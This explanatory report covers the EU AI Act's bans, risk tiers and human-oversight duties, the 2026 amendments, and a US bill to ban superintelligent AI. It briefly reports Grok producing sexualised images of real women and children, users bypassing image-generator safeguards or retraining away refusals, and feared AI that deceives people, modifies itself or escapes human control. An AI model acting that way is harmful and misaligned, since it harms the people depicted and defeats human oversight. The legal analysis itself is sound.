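# Layered AI regulation: banned uses, risk tiers and required human control

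## How a layered AI law works and where the design came from

Layered AI regulation bans a short list of uses outright, attaches heavier duties to other uses that legislators judge risky, and requires that a person can supervise a risky system while it runs and can override or stop it. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), in force since August 2024, is the fullest example. South Korea and Colorado have laws that follow the design in part, Brazil has a bill, and diplomats have discussed a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons.

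The reasoning behind the AI Act's design is in recital 26, one of the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles. According to the recital, rules should fit "the intensity and scope of the risks that AI systems can generate", so some practices call for a ban, others for requirements, and others only for openness about the use of AI. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission, the EU's executive, shows the resulting levels as a pyramid with unacceptable risk at the top, followed by high, limited and minimal risk. Human control has no level of its own because the Act makes it one of the duties for high-risk systems. It still deserves separate treatment, because a ban or a pre-sale check applies before anyone uses the system, whereas human supervision has to work every day afterwards and can go wrong in quite different ways.

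### One employer, three tools

Suppose that a company with a call centre is offered three AI products in the same month.

One of them listens to staff on the phone and scores how angry or bored they sound. In the EU this is a prohibited practice, meaning a use or product that the law bans regardless of safeguards. Under the current wording of Article 5, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, nobody may sell, put into service or use an AI system to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to both the vendor and the employer, even if staff consent or a manager reviews every score. If the vendor had made the tool for a medical or safety reason, it would be exempt from the ban but subject to other rules. The European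 Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses.

The CV-screening tool reads job applications and ranks the applicants. It is a high-risk system, meaning one the law allows but subjects to the heaviest duties, because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The vendor will have to test and document the tool before selling it. The employer will have to assign human oversight to someone who supervises the tool while it runs and is able to understand, override and stop it.

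The company also wants a spam filter, which the AI Act regulates only slightly. Article 4 obliges everyone who supplies an AI system, or uses one professionally, to support the AI literacy of their staff, even if the tool is harmless, but since July 2026 the article has not required any particular level of knowledge. The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) is therefore nearly right that spam filters "face no obligation under the AI Act". Most AI systems belong in this bottom group. A chatbot on the company's careers page would be one step higher, where the main duty is to make clear to visitors that they are talking to a machine.

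### Who owes what to whom

The duties depend mainly on two roles, which Article 3 of the Act defines. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a purely personal, non-professional activity. In the example, the software vendor is the provider and the call-centre company is the deployer. There are also roles for importers, distributors and others, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main ones.

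A provider of a high-risk system must meet most of its obligations before the first sale. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha summarises these obligations in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* (2025). The provider must run a risk-management process, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logs. It must also give deployers information about the system, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure. The provider or an outside body then checks that the system meets these requirements, a step called the conformity assessment. The provider also enters the system in an EU database.

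Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the employer. The employer must follow the tool's instructions, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and representative enough for the tool's purpose. It must also monitor the tool's performance and keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and alert the vendor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that inspects AI systems. The employer must tell job applicants when a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, and must inform affected workers and their representatives before bringing such a system into the workplace. Anyone who believes a company has broken the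 rules can complain to the regulator.

All of this depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Because the Act attaches high-risk status to uses, the same text-ranking software can carry heavy duties when a vendor sells it for sorting job applicants and almost none when the vendor sells it for sorting customer complaints. This gives providers considerable power over their own classification. The definition limits that power somewhat by including advertising, so a vendor cannot easily disclaim recruitment in the manual and promise faster hiring in the brochure. Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the stated purpose that ordinary human behaviour may well produce.

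These roles can also change. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) asks companies whether they, or those further down the supply chain, have put a new name on a system, changed its intended purpose or substantially modified it, since such changes can turn a customer into a provider. An employer that uses a general office assistant to rank applicants may have made such a change, quite possibly without noticing, and would then have the provider's duties as well as its own.

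The Act covers foreign providers who sell into the EU and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use there. It does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Where the design came from

Most of this system is older than the AI Act. Smuha calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart", and it has a counterpart for each of the following steps in EU product-safety law. The legislature writes general requirements for a type of product, such as toys or medical devices, and sorts the products by how dangerous they are. Before sale, the manufacturer shows that its product meets the requirements, with an outside body involved for the more dangerous classes. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it in every member state. European standards organisations fill in the technical detail through harmonised standards,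 and a manufacturer that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. National authorities inspect products on the market and can order recalls.

The EU chose product law for a constitutional reason as well as a practical one. It may legislate only where its treaties give it power, and the main legal basis of the AI Act is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the single market. Smuha names two motives: existing law left gaps around health, safety and fundamental rights, and the EU feared that separate national AI rules would break up the market. Product law directly addresses the second concern.

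Another idea came from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made by a machine alone. The AI Act contains similar wording in places. For instance, police who use live facial recognition in public may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely because of the system's output.

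The Commission was not planning an AI law when the GDPR began to apply. It had published an AI strategy in 2018 and set up an expert group to write ethics guidelines, which appeared in 2019 and listed human agency and oversight as their first requirement. Smuha writes that the Commission decided to pursue legislation because the expert group pointed out gaps in the law, civil society organisations demanded binding duties, and some companies wanted legal certainty. It published a White Paper in February 2020. That October, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, the leaders of the member states asked for a clear, objective definition of high-risk AI. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had the layered design, with separate rules for unacceptable, high and limited risk. Negotiators from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states'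 governments, agreed on the text in December 2023 after three days of talks.

The Act's two sources, product safety law and fundamental rights protection, do not fit together easily. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of the two and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores their structural differences. A post on the IACL-AIDC Blog, *The EU AI Act*, says that product rules fix in advance what a manufacturer must do and have so far relied on things that are easy to measure, while the content of a right such as non-discrimination emerges afterwards, case by case, through argument in court. This problem is more serious for some products than for others. An assessor can measure how often a medical scanner misses a tumour, but whether a CV-screening tool has treated a particular applicant unfairly may depend on facts about that applicant that no pre-sale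 test included. Human oversight is the part of the design that could in principle make up for this, because it involves a person in the individual case, so it matters a good deal whether that person can do the job.

The 2021 proposal also assumed that regulators could classify an AI system by its use. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do not fit that assumption, because one model can write poems, summarise contracts and rank applicants. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council and Parliament added a separate chapter for these models. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, says the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. All providers of such models must document them, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training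 data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission's AI Office directly supervises compliance with this chapter. If the CV-screening tool runs on a large language model, the model's developer must comply with the general-purpose chapter, while the vendor is responsible for the finished tool.

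### The timetable

The Act takes effect in stages. These are the main dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What begins to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the original bans, including emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
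| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further bans; deadline for older generative systems to mark their output as artificial |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses, such as CV screening |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

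The last three rows reflect the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready, and added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It also softened the AI literacy duty, narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved AI in machinery largely under machinery law and widened the AI Office's powers.

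If a vendor lawfully puts a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant date, the new duties do not apply until someone significantly changes its design. Recital 39 of the amending regulation extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private employer's CV-screening tool has no such final date. The size of this gap will depend on what regulators count as a significant change in software that vendors update every few weeks.

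### Three open questions

Among the listed sensitive uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, so the vendor of a CV-screening tool checks its own product. If the vendor checks badly, or describes the product in a way that keeps it out of the high-risk group, the authority enforcing the law has to discover this afterwards.

People may not be able to supervise these systems effectively. Even if an employer gives a recruiter all the training and authority that Article 26 requires, the recruiter may still accept whatever ranking the system produces.

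Providers test their systems, write instructions and plan oversight around an intended purpose and the misuse they can reasonably foresee. This method is hardest to apply to AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal and so may make decisions that nobody foresaw. The amending regulation contains a list of codes that sorts AI systems by type for the bodies that assess them, and it places "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies that no other code covers.

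## Prohibited uses: what a ban covers and where its edges lie

Article 5 of the AI Act bans ten practices, counting the two that legislators added in July 2026. Most of the bans apply only under certain conditions, with wording such as "significant harm" or "solely", and several have exceptions, so the article is much less strict than its headings alone suggest.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets Article 5. The Commission approved the draft on 4 February 2025, two days after the original bans began to apply. The guidelines are non-binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), so a court may interpret Article 5 differently. Applying the article also requires assessing each case individually, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the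 Bundesnetzagentur.

### How the bans are built

Each ban singles out a technique, a purpose, a place or an output.

Manipulation is the main example of a banned technique. Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal methods, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The provider need not have intended any of this, because the ban covers effects as well as objectives. If a shopping chatbot persuades someone to buy a toaster by inventing a deadline, the harm is hardly significant, so the buyer has to rely on consumer law. If the same trick persuades a pensioner to put her savings into a worthless investment,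 the ban plausibly applies.

A companion ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has the same harm threshold but does not require deception. Article 5 also forbids building or expanding a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV footage. This ban has no harm threshold, but it applies only to untargeted scraping, so it does not cover an investigator who collects pictures of one missing person.

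The ban on social scoring covers using AI to rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that either occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or is unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did. A city that used late library returns to decide who gets a nursery place would probably be banned from doing so on both grounds. Privacy World's *The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that a score is lawful if it has a specific purpose within the original context and any negative consequences are justified and proportionate. Ordinary credit scoring can therefore continue.

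The Act also bans sorting individuals by their biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or behaviour, to work out their race, what they believe about religion, philosophy or politics, whether they belong to a trade union, or what their sex life or sexual orientation is. Age is not on that list, so a camera that estimates whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol falls outside the ban. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and some police work.

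Whether emotion recognition is banned can depend on where it is used. The call centre in the earlier example may not score its staff's feelings, but Article 5 does not stop it from using the same software to score its customers'. The Act's definition of emotion recognition also refers to biometric data, such as a voice or a face, and the Commission reads the ban in the same way. The ban therefore does not cover a tool that rates the mood of employees' typed messages from the words alone.

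### Crime prediction based "solely" on profiling

Article 5 bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes the provision as limited in scope and notes that it uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Crime prediction in general stays legal, as Privacy World also stresses.

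The central case of the ban is a police force that buys software to rank residents by their likelihood of committing burglary, using their age, address, debts and type of car. Recital 42 of the Act lists several of these characteristics, along with nationality and number of children, and cites the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on what they have actually done. An officer's signature would not obviously make the ranking lawful. The exception covers systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity, and the ranking involves no such facts. Detectives who use software to help weigh a suspect's fingerprints and phone records can rely on the exception.

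The ban is harder to apply if the force adds previous convictions to the ranking. A conviction is a verifiable fact, but it concerns an old crime and not the burglary that the software predicts, so it is unclear whether the system still relies "solely" on profiling. The Commission says in its guidelines that any additional element must be real, substantial and meaningful, since otherwise a vendor could escape the ban by adding one token input. This helps against obvious evasion, but a conviction is not a token input, and a model could still give most of its weight to the postcode. An authority would have to examine how much each input contributes to the scores, which the vendor knows much better than the authority does.

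The force could also switch to software that forecasts burglaries by street. The guidelines place such forecasts outside the ban in principle because they do not assess individuals. Patrols may still stop many of the same people. The Act addresses part of this problem by listing police tools that predict offending "not solely" on the basis of profiling as high-risk. A tool that falls just outside the ban will therefore be subject to the heaviest duties once they apply.

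### Live facial recognition by police

The longest provision in Article 5 concerns police use of live facial recognition in publicly accessible places. The legal term, "real-time remote biometric identification", also covers other bodily features. Cameras capture everyone who walks past, and software compares them with a list of people the police are looking for. The definition includes short delays, so the police cannot avoid the ban by holding the footage for a few minutes.

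They may still use such a system if it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to find a suspect in a serious crime that is listed in an annex to the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

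Suppose that someone abducts a child at a railway station, and the police want to compare the faces on the station's cameras with the child's photograph. Article 5 requires the following:

1. The member state must already have a law that permits this use. Each state may allow all three purposes, some of them or none.
2. The police must have assessed the system's impact on fundamental rights and registered it in the EU database. In an emergency they may complete the registration afterwards.
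3. They must ask a court, or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding, to authorise this particular use. It may agree only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate. The use must also stay within limits of time, area and persons sought.
4. If there is no time to ask, the police may start the search and apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.
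5. They must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of the use.

The police must still follow the Act's other rules on biometric matches, including a check by two people. The arrangement resembles a licensing system more than a ban, and its strictness will vary with national law and with how closely judges examine the requests. The provision also bans only the use of these systems, so companies may still sell them. If the police search recordings the next day instead, the system counts as high-risk and lighter conditions apply, although the software may be identical and passers-by have no more say.

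### From Grok's images to two new bans

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real people. Many requests were to show women in bikinis or less, and some of the pictures were of children. The results appeared publicly on X. In January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. None of the eight bans then in Article 5 of the AI Act dealt with sexual images.

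The Commission has to review the list of prohibited practices every year, but it cannot change the list by itself. A new ban needs a new law, which the Commission must normally propose and the Parliament and the Council must pass. In this case a suitable bill was already under way, the simplification package that the Commission had proposed in November 2025, before the Grok affair. The proposal contained no ban on intimate images, but according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council added one in its negotiating position of March 2026, aimed at "nudifier apps" and child sexual abuse material. The Parliament included an equivalent ban on non-consensual intimate content.

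Negotiators reached a deal in May, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June (MLex, *EU lawmakers approve nudifier app ban in AI omnibus package*, 2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and it was signed on 8 July (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026). The law was signed about half a year after the scandal, which is quick for the EU, though it helped that legislators could attach the bans to a bill that many governments wanted for other reasons.

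The final text, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), does not name Grok, but its recitals refer to the spread of "nudification" applications. One new ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law defines it. National law may provide a defence for people with good reason to handle such material, including police investigators and testers checking whether a system's safeguards work.

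A deployer breaks these rules only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. People who use a nudifier privately are not deployers under the Act, so their liability depends on criminal law. A provider may not place a system on the market if it is intended to make such material, as a nudifier app is. A provider also may not market a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification.

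The second situation matters for general image generators. If a generator can edit photographs of people realistically, its provider will struggle to argue that sexual misuse is unforeseeable. The case then depends on the quality of the safeguards. Recital 12 of the amending regulation mentions cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. These measures must match the state of the art and account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them. If users do bypass them, the provider must take reasonable corrective action. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for larger companies at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

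It is less clear how well the safeguards have to work. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, but under the recital they need only "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. No filter stops every attempt, so the recital's standard is probably the workable one. Providers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, also cannot filter what users do on their own computers. The recital allows authorities to consider how a model is released. It leaves open whether retraining that takes little compute and removes a model's refusals counts as a "significant technical modification", which could decide whether the original provider is responsible.

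Under the new bans, a general image generator can stay on the market only if it has good safeguards. This is close to an ordinary product-safety requirement, except that violations carry the fines set for prohibited uses. By contrast, no safeguard makes a product legal under the ban on emotion recognition at work.

The bans also miss part of what caused the scandal. Recital 12 excludes realistic, partially nude depictions that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. Many of the bikini pictures therefore appear to fall outside the ban on intimate images, however humiliating the women in them found them. Legislators evidently wanted a rule that providers could build a filter around, and any such rule permits some harmful pictures.

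### The argument for banning outright

Legislators could have put these uses in the Act's high-risk group and left regulators to deal with the bad cases. The argument for banning them instead has three premises: some uses would wrong people whatever benefits they bring, case-by-case assessment would let those uses through, and legislators can describe them precisely enough to ban them.

Crime prediction best supports the claim about wrongs. If the police treat a man as a suspect because of his birthplace and his car, he can object that he has done nothing, and that remains true however accurate the software is. Many people would object similarly to a tool that guesses employees' sexual orientation from their faces, where a correct guess may be worse than a wrong one.

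The exceptions make it hard to maintain that every use on the list is wrong regardless of its benefits. Live facial recognition scans every passer-by, whether the police are looking for an abducted child or a pickpocket. If scanning wrongs the passers-by regardless of its benefits, a good purpose cannot justify it. Defenders can reply that the wrong is scanning people without a serious reason that a judge has examined, so the exceptions are part of the definition of the wrong. This is coherent, but it makes the wrong depend partly on the benefits. The EU also weighs competing interests when it defends the two new bans in Recital 14 of the amending regulation, describing them as "closely tailored" and proportionate interferences with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

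To justify most of Article 5, legislators need only believe that the harms of each banned use outweigh its benefits in nearly all cases, so that it makes sense to weigh them once, for everyone. This premise is weaker than the claim that these uses are absolutely wrong, but it fits the text better and explains why exceptions exist.

Either version needs a reason why regulators could not weigh the benefits and harms themselves. One reason is that benefits are easier to document than harms. The vendor of the call-centre tool can produce figures on complaints and call times. The strain on two hundred employees who know that software is monitoring their voices for boredom is spread thinly and difficult to measure, and few of them will risk their jobs by objecting. Under the high-risk rules, the vendor would also assess its own product. A ban rules out the whole debate, so the vendor cannot win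 it by having better lawyers.

Yet the Bundesnetzagentur's point about individual assessment also applies to the bans themselves. Someone still has to decide whether a chatbot's deception caused significant harm, or whether the consequences of a social score were disproportionate. For emotion recognition at work, the authority only has to decide whether the facts fit the ban's description, not whether the use is worthwhile, so an employer can't defend it by showing that morale improved. For manipulation and social scoring, the authority also has to weigh harms, so those bans protect people less than the word "ban" suggests.

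Precision causes the most practical trouble, because companies can avoid a precise ban by switching to a nearly identical use. Article 5's bans don't cover, for example, reading the emotions of customers instead of employees, inferring emotions from typed words instead of voices, identifying people in recorded instead of live footage, or predicting crime by street instead of by person. Defenders answer that every legal line leaves similar uses just outside it, and that many of these uses are high-risk, so companies still face duties. That answer is reasonable as long as authorities enforce the duties. It is weaker for sentiment analysis of employees' messages, which is not emotion recognition under the Act and is high-risk only if it serves a listed purpose, such as evaluating workers' performance.

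Precise lists also go out of date. The eight bans agreed in 2023 left out nudifiers, although such apps already existed. The EU repaired that omission in 2026, but in unusually favourable circumstances, because the victims were visible, hardly anyone defended the practice, and a bill was already moving through the institutions. It may take much longer to address a harm that builds up slowly inside insurance or hiring software. Broader wording would stay current for longer, but it would also catch more legitimate systems. The EU chose wording that errs towards covering too little, while an American bill on advanced AI errs towards covering too much.

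### Banning a capability instead of a use

Recital 12 of the EU's amending regulation expressly leaves providers free to develop the "technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images. The offence begins when they market an unsafe system or when someone misuses one. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead make certain capabilities illegal wherever they exist. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the US Congress in September 2026. A similar campaign is under way in Britain, where there is also a bill, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

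The American bill defines a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a wider definition that included systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. The EU uses nearly the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which leads to extra duties rather than a pause.

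A ban on uses would not achieve what the sponsors want. They fear a system that acts independently of human control, which could do its damage inside the developer's buildings before anyone sells it or uses it for a banned purpose. The AI Act does not apply to research and development on a system before it reaches the market, so Article 5 would apply too late. A fine afterwards would do little good if the harm is irreversible. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill for similar reasons. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

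An inspector can find a system's intended purpose in a sales brochure but has to test for a capability, and a system that doesn't show the capability today may do so once somebody gives it better tools or instructions. The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics" in an attempt to act early. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Taken literally, the ability to deceive is very common, since a chatbot has it if it can write a convincing villain or bluff at poker.

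*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects mainly to the bill's ban on precursors. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The list includes the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' own account, the bill would therefore outlaw systems that leading companies already have. Violations, whether intentional or reckless, would carry criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

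Further evidence has strengthened the objection. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating is debatable, but the bill's alternative condition, automating research, has no such qualifier.

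The sponsors want to halt work on today's most advanced systems, so they could accept that the bill reaches them. Sanders has compared the situation to racing towards a cliff, where a driver should brake and not merely ease off. But the pause is meant to end once the new department has rules, while the ban on precursors has no such end point in Reason's account. If both provisions mean what they appear to, a company's existing models could still be illegal after the pause until it removed abilities its customers pay for. Roll Call reports Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI, but that does not address this problem. Someone who objects to the breadth of the definitions could still support a ban with narrower ones.

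Casar has moved in that direction, proposing a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, in an interview released on 11 November. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it. A narrower bill would have to specify how much of an AI company's research people must do for it to remain legal, and inspectors would need access to the company's internal records to check.

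## Risk tiers: how a law decides which systems carry heavier duties

An AI system that isn't banned can still be classed as high-risk, and most of the AI Act's practical burden falls on systems in that class. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but contains no formula for calculating it. Suppose that a hiring tool wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in fifty, while the software in a gas boiler has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a fatal leak. To say which is riskier, someone would have to know how many people each product affects, and how many lost job opportunities are as serious as one death.

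The law assigns systems to tiers by using lists, not by calculating each system's risk. For the list of sensitive uses, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), "the only relevant determinant" is whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. A hiring tool would therefore be high-risk even if its vendor could prove it harmless, unless it met one of a few fixed exceptions, while an unlisted product would not be high-risk even if it did real damage. Legislators made rough estimates of risk when they wrote the lists, and a provider has to estimate the risks of its own product once the product is in the high-risk tier.

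The guidelines are the most detailed account of how the lists work, but they are still a draft. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so some of the examples below may change.

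### Regulated products

The first route into the high-risk tier is through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws covering products including lifts, toys, medical devices, gas appliances, cars and aircraft. An AI system qualifies by this route only if it is a safety component of such a product, or the product itself, and the relevant law requires an outside body to take part in the conformity assessment. The Act therefore relies on earlier legislators' decisions about which products were dangerous enough to need outside scrutiny.

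Some of these laws let manufacturers check their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The European Commission considers that such a product still meets the second condition, because the choice of procedure does not change how dangerous the product is. Under the July 2026 amendments, a manufacturer may still check its own product despite its high-risk status if it also applies standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover the AI Act's requirements.

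In the same amendments, the European Parliament and Council narrowed the term "safety component", which means a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or mitigate such dangers. The amendments also exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs an outside check only because it might cause radio interference no longer meets the second condition.

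An example in the draft guidelines shows what still counts as a safety component. Software that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance is meant to save energy, which is not a safety function, but it is a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide. Software that plans the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result of a fault is a cold evening or a higher bill. The draft quotes the older definition, but both conclusions appear to hold under the new one.

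The narrowing therefore looks modest. A vendor of a convenience feature can now cite an express exclusion, but whether it applies still depends on what happens when the feature fails. The definition mentions danger to property, while the exception that brings convenience features back into the tier mentions only health and safety, so it is unclear whether a feature that could flood a kitchen without hurting anyone would fall in the tier.

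Machinery law now largely governs AI in machinery, but that AI can still be high-risk. The Commission must add requirements that match the Act's to the machinery regulation, and they must apply by August 2028.

### Eight sensitive areas

The second route is Annex III, which lists eight areas of life and the particular uses within each that make a system high-risk. It does not cover other uses in those areas. Most of the examples in this table come from the draft guidelines.

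| Area | A high-risk use | A similar use outside the tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biometrics | Reading customers' emotions from their voices | Matching a traveller's face to the photo in their passport |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity | Components used solely for cybersecurity |
| Education | Deciding who gets a university place | Sorting applications by the level applied for |
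| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Helping an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy |
| Essential services | Scoring a private person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company from its balance sheet |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence for the police | An accounting firm's own checks for money laundering |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Helping officials examine asylum applications | Filing visa documents into fixed folders |
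| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge interpret facts and law | Organising the logistics of an election campaign |

Several of these distinctions depend on whom the system assesses, or for whom, rather than on how much harm could follow. For example, a bank's software may assess a business owner who is personally backing the company's loan. The Commission places that assessment outside the credit-scoring entry because the company is the main beneficiary of the loan, even though the owner may have a great deal to lose.

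### The filter

Legislators expected Annex III to catch some harmless software, so Article 6(3) contains an exemption that the Commission calls the filter. It applies only to Annex III systems. A provider can use it if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding a time for an interview.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report, without changing the conclusion.
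- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A tool that finds anomalies in a teacher's grading is the Act's own example.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that an official will need when deciding on a benefit claim.

All four conditions rest on the idea that the system does not materially influence the decision, and the Commission wants providers to interpret them narrowly. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but not if it also labels some documents "useful" and others "less useful", because that is a value judgment that may guide the official. A system that meets a condition leaves the tier without any further test of risk, even though, according to the draft, some risks may remain.

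An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling has its GDPR meaning, as in the ban on crime prediction, so it includes automated evaluation of a person's health, reliability or performance at work. Merely sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

The rule protects everyone the system evaluates, not only the people the decision affects. The draft describes a tool that compares a firm's hiring decisions with its earlier practice and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. That tool profiles the recruiters, so it stays high-risk. The filter can apply to a similar tool that looks for bias in anonymised records of completed hiring rounds.

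The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. Before selling the system, the provider must write down its intended purpose, which Annex III use it falls under, which condition it meets and why, and why it performs no profiling. The provider must also register the system in the EU database. The July 2026 amendments deleted two items from the database entry, including a summary of the provider's reasons. The authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but the public can see only which condition the provider relied on, and not why.

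### Human review, linked tools and general assistants

According to the Commission, a vendor cannot take a system out of the high-risk tier by promising that a person will make the final decision, because a person's involvement does not change the system's purpose. Exempting such systems would also be self-defeating, because it would remove the high-risk tier's legal duty to make human oversight possible. How people use the output matters only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

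Splitting the product into parts does not avoid the heavier duties either. For example, one AI agent might extract data from CVs, another might compare the data with the job description, and a third might invite the best matches to an interview. The extraction agent might pass the filter on its own, but under the draft, the authorities would judge the three as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, and the exemption would no longer apply.

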